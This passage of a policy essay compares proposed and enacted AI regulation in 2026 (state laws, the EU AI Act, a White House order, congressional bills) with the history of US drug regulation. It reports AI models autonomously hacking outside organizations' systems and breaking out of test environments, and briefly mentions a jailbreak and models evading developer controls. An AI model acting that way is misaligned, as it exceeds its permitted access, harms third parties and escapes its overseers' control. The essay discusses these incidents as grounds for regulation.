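Rising costs could have left only a few AI firms, or more efficient methods could have let many small groups build powerful models, and both have happened to some extent. Only about five labs are at the frontier, a manageable number for a regulator, but Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, and the best of these are only some months behind. Requiring American approval could delay a dangerous ability without preventing its spread. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs, though they note that European drug regulators eventually moved toward the stricter American standards.

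### State and European rules

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month and will require annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting are the main elements of all three laws.

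None of these laws requires approval. Developers largely write their own safety standards, so a company with weak standards can comply by following them. The laws' effect will depend largely on how strictly the states apply them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will also influence AI policy elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act, which passed in 2024, goes further. Since August 2025, companies that release the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The Act also requires companies to check that AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, meets its standards before they sell it, though in most cases they can do this check themselves.

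Those high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and industry had pressed for more time. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin will not have to comply until their makers significantly change the design, so the delay also exempts more systems.

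### The White House order and the Fable shutdown

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier AI on May 21, 2026, but canceled the signing because he disliked the text. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

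The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a revised order signed on June 2, requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing.

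Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic's frontier model Claude Fable 5 off the market, three days after its launch, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The administration used export control powers to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Fable and the related Mythos model. Anthropic found this too complicated to enforce and shut both down for everyone. The dispute concerned a reported jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. After private negotiations, the government lifted the controls, and Fable returned weeks after the shutdown with tighter limits.

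On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to making this a "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly completed its framework for such releases in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

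The Cato Institute argues that the order in effect created an FDA for AI without the FDA's safeguards. The FDA must follow an established process and decide on technical grounds. In Fable's case, the government gave verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation, and no company could have known which standard to meet. Cato considers this worse than formal licensing and wants Congress to write a statute. The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also considers the framework voluntary in name only.

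Cato's criticism of the secrecy is convincing, but the episode doesn't support its conclusion that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. By Cato's own account, Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. If that is right, cooperating did not protect the company.

When Trump signed the order, the law and policy site Just Security pointed out that a mandatory licensing system would have needed a basis in statute. The administration avoided this problem by using a law written for another purpose, much as the FDA had seized Elixir Sulfanilamide because of its name. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had himself written that the government should have power to block dangerous models. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection against political favoritism and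 arbitrary decisions.

In October the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so a company that broke it by dismissing a critical auditor would not be breaking the law.

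### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the main federal proposals as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Bill | Sponsors | Approval before release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Not required | Independent organizations |
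| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Required | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce secretary could block a release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval as it has worked since 1962, because a company would have to wait for a decision. The SAFE AI Act is more like the 1938 drug law, under which a company could sell unless officials objected. It is stricter in other ways, since evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which might in effect ban fully automated research.

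The bills also differ in how independent the tests would be. Private evaluators may depend on the companies for future work. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five labs to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors. But the government would have to compete for staff with labs that can pay far more.

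None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a large change from the proposals Congress considered earlier in the year. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their original FRONTIER Act, in July, aimed at uniform national standards, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version. A Senate draft in September combined federal power to block models with preemption of state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

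The bills have little time left in this Congress. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The new bills' sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. The Republican president, who opposed regulation as recently as September, could still veto them.

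### Hacking incidents and the poisonings of 1937

In July 2026 members of Congress unveiled a bill in response to a hack that an OpenAI model had carried out autonomously, an incident described as "unprecedented" in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

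More cases followed. Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their own models had entered other organizations' systems during tests.

These incidents are much easier to trace than the effects of a feed, because investigators can identify the model, the company that ran it, the system it entered and the date. They also exposed a possible gap in the law, since it is unclear who is liable when a model does something its developer never intended. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when such behavior harms third parties. When she announced the bill's outline, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

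But the hacks lack the sympathetic victims of 1937, since their known victims were organizations with damaged or exposed computer systems. The drug reformers also had the secretary of agriculture and the head of the FDA on their side. In 2026 no established AI regulator could make the case for regulation, and the president opposed it, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that September.

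It is too early to say that the hacks have failed to produce a law. Roosevelt signed the 1938 Act about eight months after the first reports of deaths, and eight months from the OpenAI incident would be March 2027. So far, the hacks may have affected what the bills contain, as the Elixir deaths did. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September. By December, two bills went further than any before them.

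The incidents can't explain all of the change. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan had already decided to support legislation before the July incident, because of the hacking abilities that Anthropic announced for its Mythos model.

Some of the proposed remedies also do not match the incidents. The models broke into outside systems during tests, so requiring more tests before release would not by itself have prevented the break-ins, and could have led to more of them if companies ran the tests carelessly. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule addresses the incidents more directly. There was a similar mismatch in 1962, when Congress responded to a scandal about a drug's safety with a rule about effectiveness.

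### One federal law

Like the food manufacturers, AI companies want a single federal law partly to avoid different rules in each state. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would override some state AI laws. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

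Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. That is plausible, since the government faced no such threshold when it used export controls against Fable. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", but after safety advocates attacked the draft, the company said it would revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

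The case for uniform rules is weaker for AI than it was for food. A jam maker in 1900 faced conflicting rules in many states. AI companies face three laws on frontier AI with much the same requirements, and can usually comply with all three by following the strictest. They have more reason to worry about the laws other states may pass.

Preemption could also give AI companies the kind of early protection that Section 230 gave platforms. AI companies have no comparable federal protection yet. If Congress overrode state laws and replaced them with only weak federal rules, future reformers would first have to repeal or amend the federal law. By then the companies would be richer and more people would depend on their products.

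AI companies have so far failed to get federal limits on state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", which leaves states free to go further. As with food, the companies' support for a federal law may matter only after voters demand action.

### Acting now or waiting

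Congress has practical reasons to regulate AI soon. Only a few companies build frontier models, and the models still run mostly on computers those companies control, so the companies can correct or withdraw them quickly. The Fable shutdown showed that this is possible within days, though it caused some harm to businesses that relied on the model. Companies can't do this with a model that people have already downloaded. As long as Congress didn't extend old models' exemptions to new ones, grandfathering would also do less damage than it did with drugs or medical devices, because companies replace their best models so often.

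Waiting for a disaster is also riskier than it was with drugs. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could learn a lot from lighter rules and reporting systems before they attempt approval. But they acknowledge that gradual learning may fail if the first severe AI disaster leaves conditions "from which it is hard to escape".

The case against regulating AI early is that legislators still don't know which harms to prevent. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models above a computing threshold. No existing model had reached that threshold when *Certified Safe* was published in 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An early rule can therefore miss an important product or be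 revoked before it covers any.

A law written in response to the 2026 hacks might focus too much on hacking. Carpenter and Ezell describe the tendency to assume that the worst possible harms have already happened. The tests in the White House order already measure only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous for another reason could pass them. Rigid rules would also delay useful models.

These objections are strongest against a statute that fixes tests or thresholds. They matter less for requirements for incident reports and evaluator access, because officials can learn from those even if legislators misjudged the danger. They also don't support leaving things as they are, since the government has already kept models off the market under standards it won't publish. That is why the Cato Institute, which dislikes FDA-style approval, still wants Congress to act.

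The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator set standards as it learned more, but most of its measures would not begin until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The regular tests would start in the summer of 2028 and would apply to models that nobody has built yet.
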